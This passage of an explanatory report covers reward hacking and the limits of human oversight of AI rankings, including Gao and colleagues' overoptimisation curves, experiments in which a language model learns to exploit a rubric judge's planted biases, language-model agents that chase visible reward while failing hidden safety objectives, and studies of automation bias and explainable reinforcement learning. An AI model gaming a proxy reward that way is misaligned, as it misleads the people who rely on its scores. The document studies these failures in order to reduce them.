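The errors discussed so far have been random, and the shrinkage formula implies that a higher score still means a better option on average. That can fail when the reward leaves something out. Suppose the search drone's reward counts detections of survivors as a proxy for the number of different people found. The two numbers may agree across four simple flights, but when the system searches thousands of flight plans, the highest-scoring plan may circle a single building and detect the same people repeatedly.

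This is reward hacking, which the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines as optimisation that favours outputs with a high proxy reward while the true reward falls. It can happen without any intention to cheat, since the drone only has to pick the highest-scored option.

A learned reward can also be wrong about options unlike its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may predict that even longer answers are better still, and a system that searches for high scores will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants.

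Their 2022 experiment measured the damage in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements are expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judge and defined the true, or "gold", reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy, either through reinforcement learning or by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. As they pushed harder, the gold reward first rose and then fell. For the second method, they fitted this curve:

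gold reward = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

The distance d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly that gain disappears. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and checked its prediction up to n = 60,000. They attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the proxy's training data, because random errors of the kind described earlier would have slowed the rise without reversing it. The judge was also a model, so the experiment leaves out any further gap between what people choose and what they want.

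Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. They treat the problem as choosing among random draws from a normal distribution with the help of noisy comparisons, which is close to the setting of the optimizer's curse. They prove a ceiling on the average gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

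M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true rewards, p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and K limits how far the system may move from its usual behaviour. When the system picks the best of n answers, K is roughly log n − 1. Once K exceeds the other term, a longer search cannot raise the upper bound and mainly increases the chance of picking an answer that was scored too high by mistake.

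More comparisons increase the gain, but slowly. In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of pairs. Going from 600 to 300,000 pairs increases √log M by only 40%. This formula fitted the results closely, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest proxy model.

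Checking that a reward model has low error on data like its training set does not rule out such failures. Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that low training error does not guarantee low regret, which is the value lost by not choosing the best option. In an extreme case, a reward model scores 10,000 repair plans with true values from 0 to 10. It gets 9,999 exactly right but gives a worthless plan a score of 11. Its average error is only 0.0011, but a system that acts on the top score will choose the worthless plan every time, with a regret of 10.

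### Reward hacking in recent language models

Developers now often use a language model as a judge to score answers against a written list of criteria, or rubric. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a judge has a known weakness. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on a judge's scores, adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature. The feature was certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular layout. They measured quality by the score without the bonus.

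The researchers tested each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight combinations, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it fell or levelled off. The other two showed no hacking, perhaps because the model too rarely produced the feature by chance. Features that happened to accompany good answers early in training took hold sooner. In the instruction task, the favoured words took hold at around step 116 and self-praise at around step 478, so a short trial could have ended before the problem appeared.

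Ordinary training raised the model's score on the health benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which another language model compares answers, some of the affected models lost little or nothing. Wang and colleagues suspect that this evaluator favored the same features. If so, a second automated judge is a poor safeguard when it shares the first one's biases.

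The researchers planted these weaknesses, so the results show how hacking develops, not how common it is in ordinary training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) provides some evidence without planted bonuses. It uses the AI Safety Gridworlds, small test environments in which the agent sees one reward while a hidden objective measures safety. Without any training on the tasks, leading language models systematically earned a high visible reward while doing worse on the hidden objective. A reviewer who saw only the visible reward would have rated these runs as successes.

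### Remedies and their assumptions

Shrinkage applies the formula for expected true value to every option and ranks the options by the results. Suppose the drone saw building A through smoke and building B clearly, and that buildings in such towns are worth 3.0 on average, with a variance of 1.

| Building | Raw score | Error variance | Score after shrinkage | Score minus one standard deviation of error |
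| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.5 | 3.00 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| B | 4.2 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

B now ranks first. Smith and Winkler show that choosing by such adjusted values removes the expected disappointment, provided the assumed averages and variances are right. Ben-Haim objects that someone must first obtain those averages and variances. If the average building were worth 5.0, the same calculation would rank A first, 4.9 to 4.4.

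Scoring the chosen option again with fresh data avoids that assumption. Like the double estimator, this works only if the two scores' errors are independent, and it leaves less data for making the choice. Where a second measurement is impractical, statisticians can instead correct the confidence interval for the winner's score. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey derived intervals that remain valid for an option chosen because it scored highest.

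Developers can also train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average or lowest score. This helps if the models make different mistakes. But if all of them learned from comparisons in which longer answers were better, they may all overrate length, and their agreement will look like confidence. Research that Aouad and colleagues cite found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

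Pessimistic scoring subtracts a margin for uncertainty, as in the last column of the table. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao that a system trained on the plain best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. The guarantee holds only if the training comparisons cover the kinds of options a good system would choose. Pessimism also makes a system pass over good options that are merely unfamiliar, as when a drone avoids every smoky building and leaves the people inside.

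Limiting the search is easier, since the system can consider fewer options or stay closer to its usual behaviour. But developers need an independent measure of the true reward to know when further search starts to lower it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for straying from the original behaviour worked much like stopping the training early, and did not raise the gold reward (their stand-in for the true reward) reached at a given distance from that behaviour.

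All of these methods can miss something the reward leaves out. If the drone's reward counts the same survivor several times, the drone may still predict its own detections very accurately. Shrinkage would then change the score little, the models in an ensemble would give similar scores, and a pessimistic margin would be close to zero. To catch the mistake, someone has to examine what the reward model responds to, or count how many different people the drone found.

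## How well people catch wrong recommendations

Two rates describe how well a reviewer handles a flawed ranking. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals she stops, and the false-rejection rate is the share of correct proposals she stops. In meaningful review, the catch rate is much higher than the false-rejection rate.

### What a reviewer's mistakes cost

Suppose a system makes 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, and the reviewer stops 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones.

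| | Proposals | Stopped | Approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Right | 950 | 95 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 | 875 |

Before the review, 5% of the proposals were wrong. Of the 875 she approves, 20 are wrong, which is 2.3%. The price is 95 good options, or about three for every wrong one she stops. If e is the share of proposals that are wrong, c the catch rate and f the false-rejection rate, then

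error rate after review = e(1 − c) / (e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

If a reviewer stops wrong and right proposals at the same rate (c = f), fewer proposals go through, but the error rate among them stays at e. As the system improves, a reviewer with fixed c and f stops more right proposals for each wrong one. If only ten of the 1,000 proposals were wrong, a reviewer who stops 60% of wrong proposals and 10% of right ones would stop six wrong ones and 99 right ones.

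How much those rejections matter depends on what happens next. If a rejected proposal simply lapses, the 95 good options are missed opportunities. But if there are only two possible answers, rejecting one means giving the other, and each of the 95 becomes a mistake. The reviewer then corrects 30 wrong answers and spoils 95 right ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 88.5%. In a two-way choice, review raises accuracy only if

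c × e > f × (1 − e)

If a system is right 95% of the time, reviewers' correct rejections outnumber their mistaken ones only when the catch rate is more than 19 times the false-rejection rate. With a ranking, the effect of a rejection also depends on the second option, which the reviewer will usually consider next. That option may be nearly as good as the first, or it may have the same fault.

Automation bias includes accepting a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission), which lowers the catch rate, and missing a problem because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). The same reviewer can also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's correct advice and raises the false-rejection rate.

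### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using a guide to features such as wing-tip and tail shape. They practised on five aircraft and learned after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, in which they had ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully obscured. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in training.

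Participants changed their answer after 23% of the recommendations. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% as background increased, then fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. In their view, novices distrust AI, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot come closest to the right balance.

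A switching rate alone can't show how well people catch wrong recommendations, because it counts switches to wrong answers along with switches to right ones. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that people adopted fewer errors or that they rejected more corrections. The paper's appendix has a more informative analysis of switches that either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Among people who had done poorly in practice, corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% of these switches as background in AI increased.

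How often people switched after AI advice also depended on their skill at the task. Those who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, and the description of the AI made little difference to them. Those with a perfect practice score switched about 20% of the time when the AI was described as tested and 16% when it was described as in training. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing, so many participants had almost no skill of their own to check the advice against.

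Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They limited the main comparison to AI advice in the five easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to settle the answer.

| | Cadets | Matched civilians |
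| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong advice, from a regression | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The regression figures are about twice as high as the percentages in the second row because the regression counts only trials with wrong advice. The 516 trials appear to include every easy round with AI advice, right or wrong, since 236 cadets × 5 rounds × the 44% of rounds that had an AI adviser gives 519. About half of that advice was wrong, so the rate for wrong advice is about 20 out of 258, or 7.8%. The same calculation for the civilians gives 18.0%. The regression also adjusts for practice scores, age, sex, attitudes to AI and background in AI, so its figures are the better guide to how often people accept bad advice.

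The cadets probably caught fewer than the 92% of wrong recommendations that those figures seem to imply, and the civilians fewer than the 82%. Participants counted as following the AI only if they switched to its answer, so those who had already chosen the same wrong answer apparently counted as having rejected bad advice.

The same problem affects the figures for rejecting right advice more seriously. If the advice was right in 258 of the cadets' trials, 229 rejections would be a rate of 89%, which is hard to believe for people who got 77% of the practice aircraft right on their own. In most of the 229 trials, the cadets had probably already given the right answer and kept it. If their first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, about 199 of the 258 already agreed with the AI. That leaves about 59 real disagreements, and the cadets refused the correction in about 30 of them.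 The true share may be above half, because the timed rounds were harder than the practice. This is still a high rate of refusal, but the experiment only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias.

It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were much better at the task (the civilians got 52% of the practice aircraft right), yet neither practice score nor background in AI predicted errors in the regression. Timing may also have mattered, since the civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues answer that identifying aircraft from a guide needs no knowledge of technology, but such knowledge can still affect people's attitude to the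 adviser. The cadets paid more attention to the adviser's record. They switched their answers nearly twice as often for a tested adviser as for one in training, while the civilians made almost no distinction.

Participants in both experiments chose between two answers, one correct, and were not shown a ranked list. The experiments also could not detect errors of omission, because participants who received no recommendation had no chance to revise their answer.

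### Random advice on whether to kill

Participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had to identify targets from memory, with no guide to consult. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images of places for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, after which participants answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded them that a mistake could kill children, and the robot told them it was fallible. Participants received no feedback on their accuracy during the task.

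| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online group's final accuracy was worse than chance. Participants' first identifications were usually correct, so a robot that disagreed at random was usually disagreeing with a correct answer. The decision to fire followed the same pattern. When the robot disagreed, participants went against their own first identification in 61.9% of cases in the laboratory and 66.7% online.

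The paper calls this overtrust, but deferring to the robot was not unreasonable given what the participants believed. When a person and a robot disagree about a question with two answers, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the more accurate one is more likely to be right, so a person who thinks the robot is better at the task should switch every time. On a five-point scale of ability at the task, the online participants rated the robot 3.78 on average and themselves 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues reply that a robot that disagreed half the time should have made people suspicious. However, people who were only about 55% confident in their own answers could also take frequent disagreement as a sign that they were making mistakes themselves.

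Participants deferred selectively. Those who kept a disputed answer had been about 66% confident in it, while those who gave way had been about 50% confident. Participants were less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements with a machine that showed its answer in a text box, compared with 67.9% for an animated humanoid.

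Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real targeting and that the participants had no relevant expertise. But the participants, much like the drone operator who sees only the total scores, had to rely on their opinion of how good the machine was.

### Specialists under time pressure

Expertise provides some protection. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of them with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, a task from their own work. The experts judged 20 images alone and then, after a two-week break, the same images with an AI's estimate beside them. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working cell detector, highly accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest.

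The AI reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. To count cases of automation bias, the researchers used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert switched to the AI's side of the cut-off. Although the average error fell, more of these switches were from a right answer to a wrong one (38) than from a wrong answer to a right one (29).

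The paper reports those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. Like the 3.9% for the cadets, this is a share of all the advice, right and wrong, so the experts' rate of accepting wrong advice must have been higher. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists are known to vary a good deal on this task, and the study had no second round without the AI to show how often they would have changed their minds after two weeks anyway.

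Time pressure did not make these cases more frequent, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. The errors averaged 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it, but this difference could easily be chance because there were few cases and the errors varied widely. There is better evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it), their reliance averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference. A countdown on single images is mild time pressure compared with the hundreds of targets a day described in accounts of military software.

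More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. Lower reliance does not necessarily mean better judgement, because an expert who discounts all advice will also reject advice that would correct a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues found that the experts were often reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first view.

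### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In the aircraft and robot studies, experimenters planted the errors, and participants knew that nothing real was at stake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screen calls about possible child maltreatment using a tool that displays a risk score. The tool sometimes displayed a wrong score, and the screeners were less likely to follow its recommendation in those cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

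A summary of the study in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains how the screeners could do this. The tool had miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services, but they could look up the correct information in their own data systems. They could judge a case without the tool's score, so they did not need to understand how the tool reached it.

This is encouraging evidence for human review of opaque scores because it comes from people doing their real jobs. The screeners treated wrong scores differently from right ones, but the evidence doesn't show that they caught most of the wrong ones. Another limitation is that records can reveal this kind of fault, but would not reveal a wrong weight in the search drone's reward.

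### People and software compared

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis mostly tests how well people review that input. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

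Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

One of the pooled studies shows the contrast well, because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

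| | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

The AI was wrong about 27% of the birds. People and the AI together reached 90% accuracy, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 percentage points, a catch rate of at least 63%. With the hotel reviews, where people alone did little better than chance, their changes spoiled more right answers than they fixed wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. These results fit that explanation, but a comparison across experiments doesn't prove it.

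Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, followed up with an analysis of only generative AI, such as chatbots. It drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis, and found similar results. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes only from the minority of experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact numbers are provisional. Still, better AI models do not seem to have removed the problem.

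A reviewer can still be useful when the software is more accurate. These averages usually count every error equally, while a reviewer may be there to prevent a few very bad ones. The reviewer in the opening example stops 30 wrong proposals and 95 right ones. If a rejected proposal lapses, she does more good than harm as long as a wrong approval is at least 3.2 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Most people would put that ratio far higher for a strike on a house with a family inside, though it may be below one for a film recommendation.

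### Rubber-stamping and refusing good advice

Accounts of how people used Maven and Lavender in the field support the belief that reviewers rubber-stamp recommendations. The problem may also get worse as systems improve. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If a better system cut the share of wrong proposals from 5% to 3% but the reviewer's catch rate dropped from 60% to 20%, the number of wrong proposals getting through would rise from 20 to 24 in every 1,000 proposals.

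The pathologists, however, often kept their first view, and many of the cadets apparently did too. People can also be openly hostile to a machine's advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical decisions, participants questioned whether a program could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those with a robot adviser reported following it blindly. But participants were describing their own reasons, and people do not always notice how much advice has influenced them.

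The two sets of findings are compatible, because people seem to defer when they are unsure and refuse when they are confident. In the robot experiments, people who gave way were less confident than those who did not. Among the pathologists, greater confidence when working alone was associated with less reliance on the AI. This pattern helps only if the reviewer's confidence is justified. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would probably raise both the catch rate and the false-rejection rate. To raise only the catch rate, reviewers need a way to tell wrong advice from right advice.

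Access to independent evidence is the best candidate explanation for why people caught wrong recommendations more often in some studies than in others. The hotline screeners had their records, and the people classifying birds could see the bird and knew enough to judge it. The participants in the robot experiments had only a fading memory to rely on. These studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

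Reviewers can also become less independent of the system they review. In the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its characteristic error after the researchers removed it. The errors did not fade over the following trials, and the bias spread to ambiguous items. A reviewer who has approved one system's rankings for months may come to share its mistakes, which would make her agreement weaker evidence that a ranking is right.

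The evidence that training helps is weaker. The cadets had more training than the civilians and followed bad advice less often, but they also differed in skill, how they were selected and when they were surveyed. Knowledge of the task probably matters more than general knowledge of AI, because it lets a reviewer reach an answer before seeing the machine's.

With feedback, participants in the robot experiments could have discovered within a few rounds that the advice was worthless. In the aircraft studies, practice rounds at least showed people how good they were at the task themselves. None of these experiments varied only feedback, so the size of its effect is unknown. Feedback is also harder to provide for a ranking of actions, because only the chosen action has a result.

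A ranked list also changes what counts as catching a wrong recommendation. Identifying an aircraft as friendly or hostile is either right or wrong, but the top option on a list may be only slightly worse than the second, so stopping it gains almost nothing. An experiment on rankings would have to count a recommendation as wrong only if another option was better by a stated margin. The study of operators supervising six search-and-rescue drones had nearly the right setting, but the researchers did not plant bad recommendations. Researchers could do this in a simulator, where they can play out every option on the list to establish which was best.

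## Explaining why one option was ranked above another

An operator in the field cannot test every option as researchers can in a simulator, so she may have to rely on an explanation from the system's software. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the score, and plausible if it seems right to the reader. It can be one without the other. The methods below differ in what they require from the system and in how they fail.

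### Splitting the score into named parts

Reward decomposition gives the operator the columns behind the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed it for systems whose reward is a sum of different kinds, such as the search drone's survivors, flight risk and battery use. The software receives each kind of reward separately and learns an action value for each:

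Q(s,a) = Q_survivors(s,a) + Q_risk(s,a) + Q_battery(s,a)

It still acts on the total. To explain why A ranks above B, it subtracts B's values from A's:

A − B = 1.0 (survivors) − 0.6 (flight risk) − 0.1 (battery) = 0.3

An operator who sees these differences as bars can tell that A leads because of one extra expected survivor and would lose that lead if flight risk had a weight of 1.5.

Some systems have too many kinds of reward for this. OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota 2, for example, added up more than ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore defined a minimal sufficient explanation. The software first adds up the winner's disadvantages, which for A is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. It then takes the winner's advantages, largest first, until they exceed that sum. Here the advantage in survivors, 1.0, is enough by itself. Finally, the software picks the fewest disadvantages that show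 why it needed all of those advantages. Here it needs only the largest, flight risk. The resulting explanation is that A should yield more survivors despite a riskier flight, and it leaves out the battery.

The bars are accurate only if every part describes the same future behaviour. Suppose that after searching A, the drone can either go on to a second building, which adds 2.0 for survivors and subtracts 1.5 for flight risk, or fly home, which scores 0 on both. Going on is better by 0.5. An older method called HRA calculates each part using the next step that scores best on that part alone. It calculates the survivors part as if the drone goes on (2.0) and the risk part as if it flies home (0). The total is then 2.0 instead of 0.5, and the bars show the extra survivors without the risk of reaching them. Juozapaitis and colleagues' method first finds the next step with the best total and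 then updates every part as if the drone will take it, which gives 2.0 and −1.5. They proved that the parts converge to the correct values when the software keeps them in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

They compared the methods in a small grid world where they could calculate the correct values exactly. Their method came close to those values, but HRA did not. In one square, the HRA agent stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its bars showed that the agent did this because HRA predicted, for every action that did not end the game, an additional reward for gold that the agent never went on to collect.

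The bars also exposed faults in a simulated moon lander. Two versions landed safely, but even close to the ground, the penalty for crashing hardly affected their choices. Those choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning (for example, for getting nearer to the landing pad). The HRA version gave huge positive values to some kinds of reward that can only be negative, which the researchers traced to the algorithm that trained the network. A single total would have hidden both problems. However, the people who read these bars were experts in the software, and the paper includes no test with anyone else.

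Reward decomposition needs a reward with named parts, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the designer has to split the reward before learning starts. The method would work for the software that advises an operator of six search drones, because that software's proxy reward is a weighted sum of named measures. A reward model trained on people's comparisons outputs a single unlabelled number, so the method would not work for it.

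### Which inputs affected the score

Other methods, such as saliency maps, can work on a finished system that has no named parts. The software covers or blurs one patch of the drone's camera image at a time, scores the action again and colours each patch by how much the score changed. Some versions calculate the effect from the network's gradients instead. If the roof of building A is highlighted, it affected the score, but the map doesn't show whether it counted as a sign of survivors or as a hazard to the drone.

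People tend to explain what a saliency map highlights with a story about what the agent has learned. Atrey, Clary and Jensen tested such stories in 2020 by changing Atari games and checking whether the maps changed as the stories implied. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, a saliency map may highlight a tunnel through the bricks, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim for tunnels. When the researchers moved the tunnel, the highlighting did not reliably move with it. They concluded that people can use saliency maps to form hypotheses about an agent, but not to confirm them.

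Shapley values put a number on each input. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose the drone's scorer uses a thermal image and a smoke reading, and gives building A 3.0 with neither, 5.0 with only the image, 2.6 with only the smoke reading and 4.5 with both. Each input's contribution is its average effect over the two orders in which the inputs could arrive:

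thermal image = ½[(5.0 − 3.0) + (4.5 − 2.6)] = 1.95

smoke reading = ½[(2.6 − 3.0) + (4.5 − 5.0)] = −0.45

The contributions sum to 1.5, the gap between 4.5 and 3.0. With many inputs there are too many orders to try, so software usually samples them. Somebody also has to decide how to compute a score "without" the thermal image, for instance by substituting a typical one. A different substitute gives different contributions.

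In 2023, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek analysed what such numbers mean in reinforcement learning and found limitations in how earlier researchers had used them. The meaning depends on which result is divided among the inputs. Contributions to the predicted action value explain a prediction, while contributions to the return the agent actually earns when it must act without some inputs explain its performance. A low battery might take 0.5 off the score of every building, so it would contribute to each prediction but have no effect on where the drone goes. To understand a ranking, the operator needs the contributions to the difference between A's and B's scores, which a chart of A's score alone does not provide.

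### Thresholds, forecasts and highlights

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the situation that would have reversed the order. For the drone, B would rank first if the forecast for A fell below 5.7 survivors, or if A's flight risk rose above 1.3. The operator can compare those thresholds with what she knows. But many changes would reverse the order, and the one the software shows affects what she concludes.

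When the input is an image, the change also has to look realistic. Huber and colleagues used a generative network to alter game screens just enough to make the agent act differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) instead uses a learned model of the environment to show people how the situation would have had to differ for the agent to take the action they expected.

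Another approach is to show what the system expects to happen. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) had their software learn, alongside Q, how often each future situation should occur after each action. Multiplying these expected counts by the rewards gives Q, so the forecast always matches the score. They also proved that no general method can recover such a forecast from Q after training, because different futures can have the same score. A score of 4.5 could mean six survivors and a risky flight, or five survivors and a safe one. Developers therefore have to collect the forecasts during training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which has the same main title as the 2022 survey, counts 31 works that explain actions by their expected consequences. It finds this the least common approach to explaining actions. Sixteen of the works use forecasts of situations and ten use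 forecasts of rewards.

All of these methods explain single decisions. For an inspector who wants to judge a system before its use, Amir and Amir (2018) proposed a summary of its behaviour in the moments that matter most. Their software measures importance by the gap between the best and worst action values:

importance(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

The drone's choice among four buildings has an importance of 4.5 − 1.7 = 2.8, which is a gap between its learned scores (Q). The software shows the inspector clips of the moments with the largest gaps. This saves hours of watching footage, but the selection depends on the drone's own scores. If the drone wrongly scores a flight through power lines about the same as a detour around them, the gap is small and the summary leaves out a moment the inspector needs to see.

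### Recognising an agent's goal

Researchers have tested these explanations by asking people whether they like them, by checking whether people understand or predict the agent better, and, much less often, by counting how many of the agent's errors people stop. Only the last method measures the catch rate directly, and good results on the others do not guarantee a higher catch rate.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson et al., 2019) tested how well 124 people understood how an agent made decisions in a simple strategy game. Participants saw the agent play with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Only the group that had both scored significantly better than the group that had neither.

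*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports two further experiments, which combined reward bars with Amir and Amir's highlights and asked people to work out what different agents prioritised. The bars were generally more useful than the highlights, but adding the highlights helped when the agents' priorities differed only slightly. The bars came from HRA, the method that gave an inaccurate picture of its own behaviour in the grid world. In one of the researchers' games, HRA learned about as well as ordinary training, but this doesn't establish that the individual bars were accurate. Such bars can show which rewards an agent weighs heavily even if they are wrong about how much of each it will get, but that error matters more when someone is judging a single ranked option.

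A harder test of an explanation is whether it helps people recognize that an agent has the wrong goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward. One ate dots, one ate energy pills and then the ghosts they make vulnerable, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants used four kinds of explanation, and tried to identify the agent's goal in four situations with each kind. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

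| Explanation | Goals identified correctly | Participants' rating of their understanding (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Video clip from a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The next action, described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants rated the written description almost the same as the video clip, although their accuracy with the description was close to chance. They rated the reward forecast lowest, although it came second in accuracy. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals, and participants were "confident" or "very confident" in 188 of 400 answers, of which about 24% were right. A designer who relied on users' ratings would have had little reason to choose the clip over the written description.

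The agent that tried to lose is the closest of the four to a system with a dangerous reward. Participants who saw the video clips recognised it in 45 of 100 cases and mistook it for one of the sensible players in the other 55. Those who saw the reward forecasts recognised it about half the time, mostly because it was the only agent with negative rewards. For the other three goals, participants with forecasts performed near chance. An agent that pursued the wrong goal for positive rewards would probably have been much harder to recognise.

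The video clips may have succeeded more as evidence about the agent's behaviour than as explanations of a decision, because they let people watch what the agent does. The experiment had no group without explanations, and some of the agents played imperfectly, which makes any goal harder to recognise. According to Towers and colleagues, the studies by Septon and by Huber also found that people did poorly at the task while feeling confident.

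### Doctors and the AI Clinician

The participants in these game studies were mostly amateurs, but several experiments have tested explanations on specialists. These experiments used the AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Komorowski and colleagues built it in 2018 from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups by their vital signs and test results. For each group, it uses reinforcement learning to estimate action values for 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and recommends the combination with the highest value. Specialists often disagree about the best dose, so a doctor who doubts the recommendation cannot check it against an agreed answer.

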